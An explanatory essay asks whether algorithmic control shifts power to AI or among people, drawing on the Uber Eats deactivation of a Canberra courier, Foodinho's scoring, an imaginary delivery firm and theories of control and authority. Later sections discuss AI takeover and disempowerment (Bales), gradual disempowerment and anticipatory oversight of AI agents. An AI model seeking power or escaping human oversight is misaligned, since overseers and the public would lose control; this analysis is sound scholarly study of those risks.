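# Does algorithmic control today move power to AI, or from some people to others?

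## The systems and the three views

Algorithmic control is the use of software to direct, rank, price, evaluate or exclude people with little or no human decision in each case. Social media companies use it to choose which posts a person sees first, ride-hailing firms use it to set fares, and delivery platforms use it to assign shifts and remove couriers. Most people agree that the practice changes who has power over whom, but they disagree about whether the power goes to the firms that run the software, to the software itself, or to nobody in particular.

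Umair Ayyub worked on Uber's platform in Canberra from September 2018, first carrying passengers on more than 18,000 trips and then delivering food for Uber Eats. On 8 July 2025 the company removed him because his ratings were too low. By then he had made over 5,856 deliveries with no recorded complaint about a defective order, according to a trade-press account, HRD's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work*. Uber Eats had introduced a minimum satisfaction rating of 85 per cent in late 2024 but did not tell him until 21 February 2025.

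A courier's rating depended on the 7.2 per cent of deliveries for which customers and merchants gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In the last 100 rated trips before his preliminary notice of removal, Ayyub had 20 thumbs down, nine of them without any explanation. That put him at 80 per cent, five points below the required 85. Uber Eats never told drivers how it measured the rating. It used a running score that began on the day it first notified the driver of the standard, and separately required 85 per cent over the last ten rated trips, which in practice means nine out of ten. After his final warning Ayyub's rating rose to 85.7 per cent, but the running score still included the older ratings and kept him below the threshold.

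Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, found that no human took part in any decision up to and including the preliminary notice. A review team in the Philippines or India then read Ayyub's reply, but it could consider only five prescribed matters, which did not include Canberra's parking, its traffic or the difficulty of delivering to apartment buildings. On 10 April 2026 a bench of three members found the removal unfair and ordered Uber Eats to take him back, overturning a ruling from that January. *Deactivated Uber drivers allege reliance on automated system leads to unfair decision-making* (Ittimani, 2026), in the Guardian, reports that the bench called the company's approach "illogical and arbitrary".

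People often dispute how much a human was involved in a decision. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million for automated deactivations of European drivers between 2018 and 2022. CNIL, the French regulator that received the drivers' original complaint, wrote in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the finding was based on the "complete absence of human intervention". Uber denies this. It says that it never automated a permanent deactivation, that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, and that it will appeal (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Reuters).

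### How a ranking score works

Behind many of these systems lies a piece of arithmetic that anyone can do by hand. Take a social media feed. When a user opens the app, the software gathers the posts that it could show, together with what the company has recorded about the user and about each post: who wrote it, what the user has clicked on before, how long the user lingered. A learned model (a program whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data, not from rules written by engineers) then predicts how likely this user is to do certain things with each post, such as like it, comment on it or share it. The software multiplies each of these probabilities by a weight, which is a number that fixes how much that action counts. It adds up the products and sorts the posts by the total, highest first. In symbols, with *p* for a predicted probability and *w* for a weight:

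score = (*w*-like × *p*-like) + (*w*-comment × *p*-comment) + (*w*-share × *p*-share)

Suppose the software is ranking two posts for one user. Post A is a photograph of a neighbour's garden, and Post B is a quarrel about parking permits. The numbers here are invented, but Facebook has ranked posts with a sum of this kind.

| Action | Predicted for A | Predicted for B | First set of weights | Second set of weights |
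|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Comment | 0.02 | 0.12 | 1 | 5 |
| Share | 0.01 | 0.03 | 3 | 3 |
| **Score of A** | | | **0.35** | **0.43** |
| **Score of B** | | | **0.31** | **0.79** |

With the first set of weights, the garden post ranks first, with a score of 0.35 (0.30 + 0.02 + 0.03) against 0.31 (0.10 + 0.12 + 0.09) for the quarrel. If only the weight on comments changes, from 1 to 5, the quarrel wins by 0.79 to 0.43. The order flips once a comment counts for more than 1.4 likes. The posts, the user and the predictions stay the same, and the order changes because someone at the company changed one weight.

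However, the model itself calculated the 0.12, using parameters that training had fitted to the past behaviour of a great many users. An engineer who wants to know why it came out as 0.12 and not 0.08 may have no short answer. Much of the disagreement over algorithmic control comes from looking only at the numbers people set or only at the numbers the model calculates.

Delivery platforms rank couriers in a similar way, but often use records of past conduct instead of the feed's predictions. Foodinho, the Italian company of the delivery firm Glovo, gave each courier an "excellency" score. Couriers with high scores chose their hourly delivery slots first, so a courier with a low score could find none left, according to *Italian supervisory authority fines Foodinho over its use of performance management algorithms*, a post on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy. A second algorithm, called Jarvis,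 assigned the orders. Foodinho told inspectors how it weighted the score: 35 per cent for work in hours of high demand, 35 per cent for productivity on the platform, 15 per cent for customer ratings, 10 per cent for orders delivered and 5 per cent for feedback from merchants. If customer and merchant feedback had counted for 70 per cent, and busy hours and productivity for 20 per cent, a well-rated courier who worked quiet afternoons might have had first choice of slots. Foodinho later used four parameters, measured over 28 days, and gave recent work more weight, according to QuotidianoPiù (2024).

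Ayyub's case was simpler than either of these. Uber Eats used one measure, no weights between different actions, and a cut-off instead of a sorted list.

A system's objective is the quantity it is built to raise, such as the weighted sum in a feed or profit per trip in a system that sets fares. The owner usually wants something slower and harder to count, such as users who are still there in five years or food that arrives hot and intact. The firm therefore uses a proxy, a measurable stand-in that can differ from what the owner wants. Thumbs ratings are a proxy for good service. One merchant marked Ayyub down with the words "no delivery bag", though he gave unchallenged evidence that he always used one. A customer may also give a thumbs down for a late dinner when traffic caused the delay. Foodinho's score had the same weakness. Portolano Cavallo's *Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*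 describes how it penalised couriers who were slow to accept an order or turned one down, and how only negative feedback affected it. A courier who is slow to accept may be idle, or may be cycling in heavy traffic.

### Who sees what, and who can change it

The owner is the firm that runs a system, or the person who commands that firm, and can order changes to the system or switch it off. On paper the owner's position is clear. Glovo, for example, tells couriers in its privacy notice that it decides how and why it processes their data. But a firm acts through people, and each of them has a different view of the system.

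Executives see totals such as revenue, delivery times, complaints and the cost of support staff. They can set a new target, hire more reviewers or abandon a system, but they seldom hear about individual couriers. Managers turn the target into rules. Someone at Uber Eats chose 85 rather than 80, and someone wrote the list of five matters. Engineers write the code, train the models and can read every weight. They are best placed to notice when a proxy has gone wrong, but they normally need a manager's approval for any sizeable change. Reviewers, like those who read Ayyub's reply, see an individual person's case but can do almost nothing about it.

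Users see the order of the posts but not the weights that produced it. Every click becomes data for the next prediction, so users affect the system without choosing to. Customers of a delivery app have a little more influence because they can give a thumbs up or down.

Workers have the most at stake and can see the least of how the system works. Foodinho did not tell its couriers how the algorithm worked, as Portolano Cavallo notes. A worker may not even be able to tell whether a program or a person has acted. Sebastian Galassi, a Glovo courier, died after a road accident while making a delivery in Florence on 1 October 2022. His family then received an email saying that Glovo had deactivated his account for breaching its terms and conditions. Italy's data protection authority opened proceedings on its own initiative after press reports of the deactivation, as Garante Privacy (2024) recounts.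 According to a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Glovo said that it had suspended the account to protect Galassi's identity and that an automatic message had gone to the family by mistake. If that is right, the company decided to suspend the account and only the message was automatic. The case is therefore a poor example of an algorithmic firing, though people may often take it for one, but it does show how little a recipient can infer from such a message.

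### Three readings of one removal

On the owner-power view, algorithmic control moves power from workers and users to the owners of the systems. The software lets an owner apply its wishes to thousands of people at once and revise those wishes whenever it likes. Ben Waber, who runs the behavioural analytics company Humanyze, holds this view. In Pew Research Center's *Themes from those who expect tech will not be designed to allow* (2023), a collection of experts' answers on whether people will control important decisions in 2035, he wrote that leaders of organisations make the design decisions and that the people affected have little ability to question them. On this view, Uber Eats removed Ayyub, through a rule that it had written and could have changed.

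The loss-of-control view holds that people, owners included, are beginning to lose control to automated systems. David Barnhizer, an emeritus professor of law who also answered Pew Research Center, wrote that technologists, governments and corporations are running an experiment over which they have "virtually no control". Holders of this view find it striking that, in the Canberra case, a series of warnings and notices went out without any human decision, and that the process then left employees unable to weigh what the man in front of them was saying. The rating rule was crude arithmetic that any engineer could have followed, but they worry about the same arrangement with a learned model in place of the rule.

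On the competition view, rivalry between firms determines what the systems do, so no person is free to steer them. A platform that paid people to hear every courier out would take on a large cost that its rivals avoid. Uber, for example, has a few hundred local staff in Australia and tens of thousands of drivers, as Ittimani reports. Barrett Caldwell, an industrial engineer at Purdue University, came close to this view when he told Pew Research Center that executives can be under pressure to rush technology to market while their engineers would rather take the time to perfect it. He did not claim, as the competition view does, that nobody can resist this pressure. Related reasoning appears in the thesis of gradual disempowerment, which holds that people lose influence step by step as institutions need them less, without any AI seizing power.

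The experts who answered Pew were not a representative sample, and counting their opinions would not settle the question, but their comments state the first two views bluntly. Claude Fortin, a researcher in Montreal, wrote that "at its source, the control is in the hands of the humans" who have power over how algorithms are made and used. James Morris, an emeritus professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that nobody can work out how learning programs reach the goals they are given, not even the people who start them. Both could be true, because Fortin is talking about who decides and Morris about who understands, and a person can switch off a machine that he does not understand.

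Some experts hold more than one of these views. Morris also expects the owners of the robots to make large profits while many other people go without work, which is the owner-power view. Barnhizer expects a small group of people allied with AI systems to "lord it over" everyone else for a generation or so, and says what comes after that is unknown. Peter Lunenfeld, who teaches design at UCLA, objects to the word "loss." He told Pew Research Center that people are not in charge of the important decisions now and rarely or never have been. He thinks existing powers are more likely to take control of AI than AI is to take control on its own. If he is right about the past, people were often unable to reach anyone with authority long before couriers were managed by software, and the software has only made it cheaper to keep a courier in that position.

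Several people might have changed the result in Ayyub's case. Five customers might have given a thumbs up instead of a thumbs down. A reviewer might have listened if the list had included a sixth matter. A manager might have set the threshold at 80, which Ayyub's last hundred ratings before the notice would have met, or an executive might have decided that a courier with thousands of deliveries deserved a phone call. The tribunal did change the result, nine months late. The three views each address who could have changed the outcome. On the owner-power view, the manager and the executive were free to act all along. Those who fear a loss of control expect fewer people to be able to change such results as the systems become harder to follow. Those who blame competition doubt that a firm could keep making the kinder choice and stay in business.

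## What it means to control an automated system

A manager at Uber Eats could have set the rating threshold at 80. Whether the company therefore controlled the system that removed Umair Ayyub depends on what control means. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even researchers who write at length about losing control to AI seldom define control. They define being in control as being able to choose goals that are "plausibly attainable" but would not come about anyway, and to reach them reliably. A goal is a state of the world that somebody wants, or a range of such states, such as an office temperature between 18 and 22 degrees.

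Each part of the definition excludes something. Nobody can control a journey faster than light, because physics rules it out. A person hoping to win a fair lottery is not in control, because a win is possible but not reliable. Humanity does not control the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. The definition also shifts attention from what people command to what they can bring about. Chin and colleagues give the example of a farmer who cannot cook and so will go hungry after a great harvest.

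On one account of control, an entity sets a goal and uses a system to reach it. An entity can be a person, a company or a whole research community. A sufficiently goal-directed AI could be one too on this account, though whether software can hold power is a separate question. A system can be a thermostat or a workforce.

### Four requirements, and a company to try them on

Ladle, an imaginary company, has 150 couriers who deliver hot meals in a hilly city. A learned model predicts how long each free courier would take to deliver an order, and the software gives the order to the courier with the shortest predicted time. Every Sunday the software closes the accounts of the three couriers who were slowest relative to their predicted times. The model's data include distance and traffic but not steepness, so couriers who work uphill appear slow. The owner wants 90 per cent of meals to arrive within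 35 minutes, and usually 93 per cent do. She also wants to lose no more than 5 per cent of couriers in a month.

Chin and colleagues give four requirements for control. The owner must be able to set goals and to change them. If ice makes a 35-minute target impossible, she can change it to 50 minutes for the night. If she has promised a lender 35 minutes all year, she has lost some control, even though every machine still works.

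The system must also contain a working control loop, in which it senses what is happening, decides what to do, intervenes, and then senses what the intervention changed. Ladle has such a loop for delivery times, because couriers' phones report each arrival and the software adjusts within minutes. Its loop for keeping couriers fails at the sensing stage, because Ladle counts a courier as gone only after 90 days without a login, and by then he is already working for somebody else.

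W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of feedback and regulation), introduced the idea of requisite variety. A system must have enough capacity, and enough different responses, to counter the disturbances it meets. A heating system fails if its boiler is too weak for a blizzard or if it reads the temperature only once a year. On a dry evening Ladle receives 300 orders an hour and each courier can carry three, so 100 couriers are enough. On a wet Friday it receives 480 and each courier can carry only 2.4, so it needs 200. Ladle has 150 couriers, which leaves 120 orders an hour undelivered. If the manager's budget covers only 120 couriers, the shortfall grows to 192. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do (its intrinsic variety, here 150 couriers) from what it will do (its effective variety, here 120). Only effective variety counts towards control, so a budget limit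 can make a firm lose control of its delivery times.

Finally, the goals of the parts must sufficiently match the goals of the whole. A courier can learn the guitar on his days off without affecting Ladle, but the Sunday rule conflicts with the owner's goal of losing no more than 5 per cent of the couriers. The rule closes twelve accounts in four weeks, which is 8 per cent of the couriers, and nobody at Ladle has done that calculation.

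Closer alignment leaves workers with fewer options. The more exactly Ladle prescribes a courier's route, the less the courier can do when a bridge closes. Chin and colleagues see this trade-off between alignment and variety in most organisations. They say a trade union widens workers' options but, from management's point of view, also adds a possible source of misalignment.

Control is therefore always relative to who has it and at what level. Chin and colleagues write this as a function, *f*(*g*, *s*), which gives "yes" when *g* is a plausible goal and *s* is a system that can reliably reach it. An entity is in control of a goal if some system available to it gives a "yes" for that goal. Ladle's owner controls delivery times but not staff losses, although the same software affects both. In Chin and colleagues' example, a delivery company can get parcels delivered on time without deciding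 how the driver handles the truck or unloads the parcels.

Chin and colleagues also hold that people can lose control without an AI gaining any. Their examples are courts flooded with AI-generated fake evidence and research journals flooded with fake submissions. The journals' editors can no longer reliably find the good papers, and nobody else has taken over that job. Ladle's owner would be in the same position if automated accounts placed 200 false orders an hour. The competition view, that owners have lost control and nobody has gained it, depends on such losses being possible.

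### Tracking human reasons and tracing outcomes to a person

Moral philosophers developed a different account of control from the debate over autonomous weapons. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapon systems, and the phrase still has no universally accepted definition. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) based their account on a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. They set two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

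To meet the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is whether the system would have behaved differently if the reasons or the facts had been different. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare tracking to the way a thermometer's mercury moves with the temperature but not the humidity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It did well on its pictures because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

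Ladle's Sunday rule has the same defect. The manager wants to remove couriers who dawdle, but a courier who is ten minutes late because of a hill gets the same score he would have got if he had been ten minutes late because he stopped for a cigarette. The rule therefore does not track the manager's reason.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold her to account for it. She need not be at the controls when the system acts. Similarly, a drunk driver who can no longer steer is responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive.

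Suppose Ladle's engineer knows about the missing gradients and has described them in a report that only engineers can open. He thinks closing accounts is the manager's business. The manager agrees, but she believes the list shows who is lazy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same arrangement in an army, where programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overrate the weapon. They conclude that nobody satisfies the tracing condition, which leaves a gap in responsibility even though everyone meant well.

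The table applies both definitions to Ladle. The third column follows Chin and colleagues, and the last two follow Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven.

| Person | Goal | In control of that goal? | Does the software track this person's reasons? | Can we trace a wrongly closed account to this person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Nine meals in ten within 35 minutes | Yes, on most nights | Yes for speed, no for keeping couriers | No: she expects blame but has never heard of the gradient problem |
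| Engineer | Predictions within four minutes of the truth on average | Yes | Partly: it runs his code but ignores his worry about hills | No: he knows the flaw but thinks that others answer for it |
| Manager | Every shift filled | Usually, but not on wet Fridays | Partly: it closes three accounts, as she chose, but not the idlers' | No: she accepts the blame but misunderstands the list |
| Courier | €120 in a five-hour evening | No: he cannot affect which orders he receives | No | No: he knows the hills but has no part in the decision |
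| Customer | Dinner by eight | Yes: she can order earlier or cook | Yes for speed | No |

The two definitions lead to different conclusions about the same company. The owner controls her delivery times, but the closing of accounts is not under meaningful human control because no single person meets both parts of the tracing condition. The engineer and the manager could fix that by talking for an afternoon, without changing the code. The couriers on the hill would benefit only if the manager then acted on what she had learned.

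Now suppose the owner knows about the gradients and is pleased, because uphill deliveries lose money and the rule drives off the people who make them. The same couriers lose their accounts, but now the software tracks her reasons and anyone can trace the outcome to her. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this consequence. In their example, a commander uses a weapon knowing that it cannot comply with the laws of war. They say the weapon is under meaningful human control and the attack is unlawful. An owner's control therefore does not protect workers, and on the owner-power view it is what they have to fear.

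The courier may know far more than the customer about how the software behaves, but the main difference between them is that she can get her dinner elsewhere. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that people's responsibility should match both their ability and their authority to control a system. At Ladle, the engineer has the ability to fix the rule but the manager has the authority, so it would be unfair to hold either of them fully responsible.

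### Understanding, foresight, signatures and switches

The customer controls when she eats without knowing how the model works, so control doesn't require understanding the mechanism. She does need to know what her actions will bring about. Chin and colleagues cite Conant and Ashby's (1970) theorem that a good regulator must have a model of what it regulates. Her own model is crude (order at seven, eat by eight) but good enough for her goal.

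Liu and Xu set a stricter standard. They hold that meaningful human control combines understanding, the power to intervene and traceable responsibility, and that people must understand how an AI system makes its decisions. By that standard, an owner whose learned model is opaque lacks meaningful control even if the model meets all her goals. How much a person needs to understand seems to depend on the goal. The owner can check whether meals arrive on time with a stopwatch, but to ensure that each courier receives a fair decision, she has to know the grounds for it.

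Control is also distinct from foresight. A thermostat controls a room's temperature by measuring and correcting it, without forecasting the weather. Similarly, a firm that notices problems within an hour can do without predictions that a firm relying on quarterly reports needs. People can also foresee things they don't control, such as the sunrise. Foresight matters more for tracing, which requires someone to be in a position to understand a system's possible effects.

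A person who signs each decision may have little control over it, even though many people would feel safer with the signature. Ladle assigns 300 orders an hour on a dry evening, so a clerk who had to approve them all would have twelve seconds for each. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an operator who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. Engineers would say he is "in the loop", but he has neither the information nor the options to change much. Uber Eats's reviewers were not much better off, because they were limited to five permitted matters.

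Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, make a related argument about AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. They imagine an agent that handles a professor's letters, dozens of items an hour. If she approves every item, she might as well not have the agent, but if she looks only at overall patterns, she will notice some harms too late. They propose that before the agent starts, she should set rules, values and conditions for referring a case back to her. She should then read its logs and revise those terms. Ladle's owner could similarly set the software to refer a case to a person whenever a courier's slow trips cluster in one district.

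Baum and colleagues also borrow a distinction between near and distant reasons. A self-driving car can respond to near reasons by braking, merging and giving way correctly every time, yet still not follow a distant one, such as the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Likewise, a clerk at Ladle might find nothing wrong with any single assignment while the company lost its best couriers.

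An off switch gives less control than it seems to. Suppose the engineer leaves, nobody else can change the code, and the owner can only stop the software or let it run. She can reliably halt deliveries for an evening, but she can't make them faster or make decisions fairer, because she has only two responses to a city with hundreds of different problems. In Ashby's terms, she lacks variety. The switch is useful in a disaster bad enough to justify losing a night's revenue, but it can't fix a rule that treats three couriers a week unfairly.

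She would be in a better position if she still had staff, because she could threaten to close the service unless somebody repaired the model. Chin and colleagues count such incentives as a way of intervening. When public bodies delegate work to AI, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, separately ask whether people can understand the decisions, whether they can reverse the delegation, and whether they can challenge the decisions. The switch only lets the owner reverse the delegation.

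### The shepherd and the flock

In Chin and colleagues' summary of the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's control paradox, more control in some areas tends to come with less in others. Di Nucci's book *The Control Paradox* (2020) is about technology that people adopt to improve their control and then fear will take it from them. Chin and colleagues illustrate the paradox with a shepherd, who can use a dog to move a flock into the next valley without choosing where each sheep steps. A shepherd who put each sheep on its own lead would decide every step but might never reach the valley. Similarly, managers who restrict skilled staff too tightly can miss the solutions they hired them to find.

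An owner therefore does not lose control merely because they cannot predict or choose individual assignments. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio (2014) argued in *Who's Afraid of Robots?* that a lack of direct and conscious control is not in principle a reason to fear machines, and that the difficult task is to work out how much people can sustainably delegate. The owner's control is at risk if the system stops responding to instructions, or if the owner can no longer see its overall results. Studying individual assignments would not reveal either problem.

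Each sheep in a flock chooses its own steps, but none chooses the valley. A courier may likewise have control only at a low level, picking his own turns and perhaps his own hours but not the district he works in or how much he takes home.

Some theorists would deny that even the shepherd is in control. Watson and Brezovec (2025), as discussed by Chin and colleagues, argue that outsiders can disturb a social system but never command it, and should attune themselves to it instead. Chin and colleagues reply that someone who watches how a system works and shapes its conditions so that it reliably moves towards what he wants is already in control, though imperfectly. This reply is persuasive in the shepherd's case. In a firm's case, it depends on evidence that changing the conditions reliably produces the desired results.

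### When a disappointment is a loss of control

Even if control means getting what one sets out to get, a single late dinner is usually not a loss of it. Chin and colleagues say that nobody has absolute control and that people have been losing control in various ways for a long time, but their definition excludes most disappointments. Nobody can lose control of a goal that was never plausible, and one failure does not show that a method is unreliable. Engineers who aim to keep a machine running 95 per cent of the time expect it to be down for the rest, and Ladle's target allows for one late meal in ten. A person who claims to have lost control should also be able to say which requirement failed, for example because a sensor reports too late or because she can no longer change the goal.

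The objection still has some force, because Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to the context and to whoever sets the goal. If 93 per cent of meals arrive on time, an owner who wants 90 per cent is in control but one who wants 99 per cent is not, even if they run the same software. People could also regain control by wanting less. The courier who cannot earn €120 might settle for €60, earn it every night and count as in control of his income. Chin and colleagues partly answer this by observing that people with more resources can plausibly pursue more goals. That suggests judging the courier's control by the range of goals he could achieve as well as by his success at the ones he has settled for, although the range is much harder to measure.

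Anyone who says that people have lost control to software should therefore specify the person, the goal and the standard before looking at the results, and check whether that person could reach the goal earlier. Ladle's owner has lost control of delivery times if the share of meals delivered on time falls from 93 per cent to 70 and neither a new model nor more couriers can restore it. The courier has lost control of his earnings if he could reliably make €120 when a human dispatcher took his requests but no longer can. If the dispatcher ignored his requests, the courier had little control to lose, and the software has only replaced the dispatcher.

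## Whether an algorithm can hold power

Software that replaces a dispatcher can send a courier up a hill in the rain, as he could. Unlike the dispatcher, who wanted things such as a quiet shift and a bonus, it has no wants. Whether it can still hold the power he had depends on what kind of power is meant.

*AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) uses philosophers' distinction between power over people and power to do things. Roughly, one person has power over another if he can get her to do what she would not otherwise do. A person has power to do things if they can carry out a broad range of actions. Power over someone need not harm them. A good basketball coach decides who trains and who plays where, but the players consent and their careers benefit.

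Ladle's software seems to have power over the couriers because it gets them to cycle up the hill. But ice on the hill also makes them do things they would not otherwise do, and people don't say that ice has power. A definition of power could require an aim, which would exclude both the software and the ice. It could instead require an output that people treat as an instruction, which would include the software but not the ice.

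The software has much less power to do things than its owner has. It can assign an order or close an account thousands of times a day, but it cannot borrow money or hire a lawyer. It mostly expands what its owner can do. An AI agent with a bank account would have more power to do things itself.

Some philosophers do hold that power requires a will. Philip Pettit argues that one party dominates another when it can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity, even if it never does, so a slave with a kindly master is still unfree. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies this idea to social media and targeted advertising. In one example, a man shopping secretly for an engagement ring uses a private browser window so that advertisements on other devices do not give him away. Nobody has interfered with him, but he has changed his behaviour because of what the advertising system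 could do.

Hamilton also reports an objection from Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who argue that algorithms have no will and so cannot dominate anyone. They add that replacing officials with algorithms may even reduce domination, because officials have moods and prejudices. But they accept that a bank's lending algorithm might transmit the will of the people who made it, unless customers can challenge its decisions. On this reasoning, domination requires a will, but the will can belong to someone behind the software.

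### Three ways to be disempowered

Bales distinguishes three things that could happen to people if AI systems gained a great deal of power. Domination is illegitimate power over them. Incapacitation is the loss of their ability to build a good life, which includes getting food and shelter and making friends. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. His paper is about AI systems that seek and seize power. He assumes for the sake of argument that they succeed, though he guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably.

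A ranking system without aims could still incapacitate people, because incapacitation depends on what a person can no longer do. If every delivery firm in a city ranked couriers by a score like Foodinho's, a courier with a low score might be unable to pay his rent.

It is less clear whether an algorithm can dominate people. Bales leaves open what makes power illegitimate, but suggests that one factor is whether it responds to the interests of the people under it. Uber Eats's rating rule could not respond to Umair Ayyub's interests, so by that standard the rule dominated him. By Pettit's standard, only the company could have dominated him, because only it had a will.

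A single ranking system could hardly disenfranchise humanity. Bales argues that a system with a narrow goal, such as advising on one stock trade within the next minute, would have little reason to take control of civilisation. He adds in his notes that many such systems might together incapacitate or disenfranchise people without aiming to. This possibility matters most for the thesis of gradual disempowerment, but Bales sets it aside because it would need a paper of its own.

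Bales counts even the whims of a single dictator as human influence. By his definition, if five company owners decided everything, almost everyone would have lost their say, but humanity would not be disenfranchised. The owner-power view and the fear of disenfranchisement are therefore about different losses, and preventing one might do nothing to prevent the other.

### The right to decide and the power to decide

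The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over directors, and directors over executives, but both often approve whatever those below them propose.

In their model, a superior employs a subordinate to find a project. Some of the possible projects would be disastrous, so neither of them would choose blindly. The superior learns which projects are good with probability *E*, and the subordinate learns it with probability *e*. If she knows, she picks her favourite, which is worth *B* to her. If only he knows, he recommends his own favourite, which on average is worth α*B* to her. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests coincide. She accepts his recommendation, because the alternatives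 are doing nothing and guessing. Before the cost of her own effort, she can expect

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α*B*

Suppose *B* is 100, α is 0.6, *E* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.5. Her expected benefit is 20 + 24 = 44. She makes the choice herself in 20 per cent of cases. In 40 per cent she approves his choice, so he has real authority, and in the remaining 40 per cent neither knows enough to act.

Now suppose she takes on more staff and has less time for each, so that *E* falls to 0.1. If he works no harder, she expects only 37. But he has more reason to investigate, because she is less likely to overrule him. If *e* rises to 0.7, she expects 47.8, which is more than before, even though he now decides in 63 per cent of cases. An owner can therefore give up a good deal of control and still gain.

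Her reasons for approving don't depend on why his favourite differs from hers. In the model, the two differ because he gets private benefits, such as perks or an easier job. A program gets none, but its recommendations can still differ from what she wants because it uses a poor proxy, as Ladle's does when it ignores hills. If she knows too little to do better, she will approve them anyway. Applied to software in this way, real authority requires the software to have an information advantage and someone to defer to it, but it doesn't require the software to have aims.

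The benefit of overruling less often does not carry over so easily to software, because a program does not try harder when nobody overrules it. An owner who checks her software less often gets the 37, and she will reach 47.8 only if the engineers improve the software.

Aghion and Tirole also show that a superior checks less when a decision is urgent, as it is for the Ladle clerk, who has twelve seconds for each order. They suggest measuring real authority partly by counting how often superiors overrule subordinates. A low count can understate a superior's authority, because a subordinate may not propose what he expects her to reject. With software, it is easier to make the opposite mistake and credit the clerk with control he doesn't exercise. If he never overrules the software, he may agree with every assignment or he may not have looked. Ladle could find out by inserting some absurd assignments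 and counting how many he stops.

### The emperor's brush

An uninformed superior has good reason to defer. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes how someone might defer even when she suspects that she knows better. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor of China abolished the post of prime minister to hold all executive power himself. No one person could deal with all the reports from the provinces, so a body of secretaries came to read them and attach a proposed reply to each. Only the emperor could approve a reply or write a new one. Approving took a stroke of the brush, but to refuse he had to go back to the papers, work out a better answer and write it. Because approving was so much easier, the secretaries' drafts in effect became the decisions.

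Niu thinks that officials who work from AI drafts are in the same position, and that blame makes it worse. An official who overrides the machine and is wrong bears full responsibility for ignoring an advanced tool, while one who follows it when it is wrong can often point to its good record or say that nobody could have seen how it reached its answer.

To illustrate how strong this effect could be with invented numbers, suppose that she would receive 10 units of blame for a wrong override and 2 for a wrong approval. She thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the draft is wrong. Her expected blame is 0.4 × 10 = 4 if she overrides it and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 if she approves it, so she signs a draft that she believes is probably wrong. She would refuse only if she were more than 83 per cent sure that it was wrong, and that threshold would be higher still if she counted the hour it takes to write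 her own.

Niu calls the result the Chancellor Trap. The person at the top keeps the right to decide, while the capacity to govern moves to whatever controls the drafts, the flow of information and the measures of good performance. A ranking system resembles an earlier stage of this history, when Tang dynasty eunuchs who began as messengers came to decide which reports reached the emperor first. They could influence his decisions without forging anything, because a report of famine that arrived after he had approved a military campaign could not affect that approval.

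According to Niu, the tax authority in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal used an algorithm that treated dual nationality, among other things, as a sign of possible fraud. Case officers could in theory review each file, but in practice they could not overcome the presumption of guilt that came with a high-risk label. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman 2026) expresses a similar worry mathematically. It defines a person's power as what she can still guarantee whatever the AI advises, and this power shrinks as she comes to rely on the advice.

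Niu's statistical evidence is weaker than the historical evidence. Niu compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found fewer publicly recorded AI failures where states had more administrative capacity and more digital administration. Capable bureaucracies may absorb failures before the public hears of them, or they may make fewer mistakes. In either case, the figures do not show whether officials defer to machines. The history of the Ming secretaries does show that drafting can give people power, but unlike algorithms, the secretaries had careers of their own.

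### A fourth holder of power, or somebody's instrument

Some writers conclude that certain AI systems now hold power themselves. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) place them beside people, the state and enterprises as a fourth kind of actor in society, without claiming that they are conscious or have moral standing. They count something as an actor when others must arrange their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. Their examples include a fraud-detection system that flags an account, which leads the bank to freeze it. They point out that people came to treat companies as actors for practical reasons, without supposing that a company has a soul. Markets do not qualify, because nobody can trace a particular decision to a market as they can to a firm or a program.

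The opposing view is that AI is an instrument and the power belongs to whoever owns it. This seems the natural reading of Ayyub's case. For him, the rating rule meets all three parts of the definition, since he had to work around it, its warnings counted as decisions and he couldn't override it. Yet it was a simple calculation that Uber Eats could have changed in an afternoon. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues reserve the label for a subset of AI systems, but their definition alone would cover much simpler things, perhaps even a speed camera.

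Some people can easily override a system that others cannot, so the same system can be an actor to the courier and a tool to the company. The fourth-actor view challenges the owner-power view only if owners also find the system hard to override. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that this happens when organisations redesign their procedures around a system, train staff to work with it and build other technology on top of it, so that removing it becomes very disruptive. Whether a given firm has reached that point is an empirical question.

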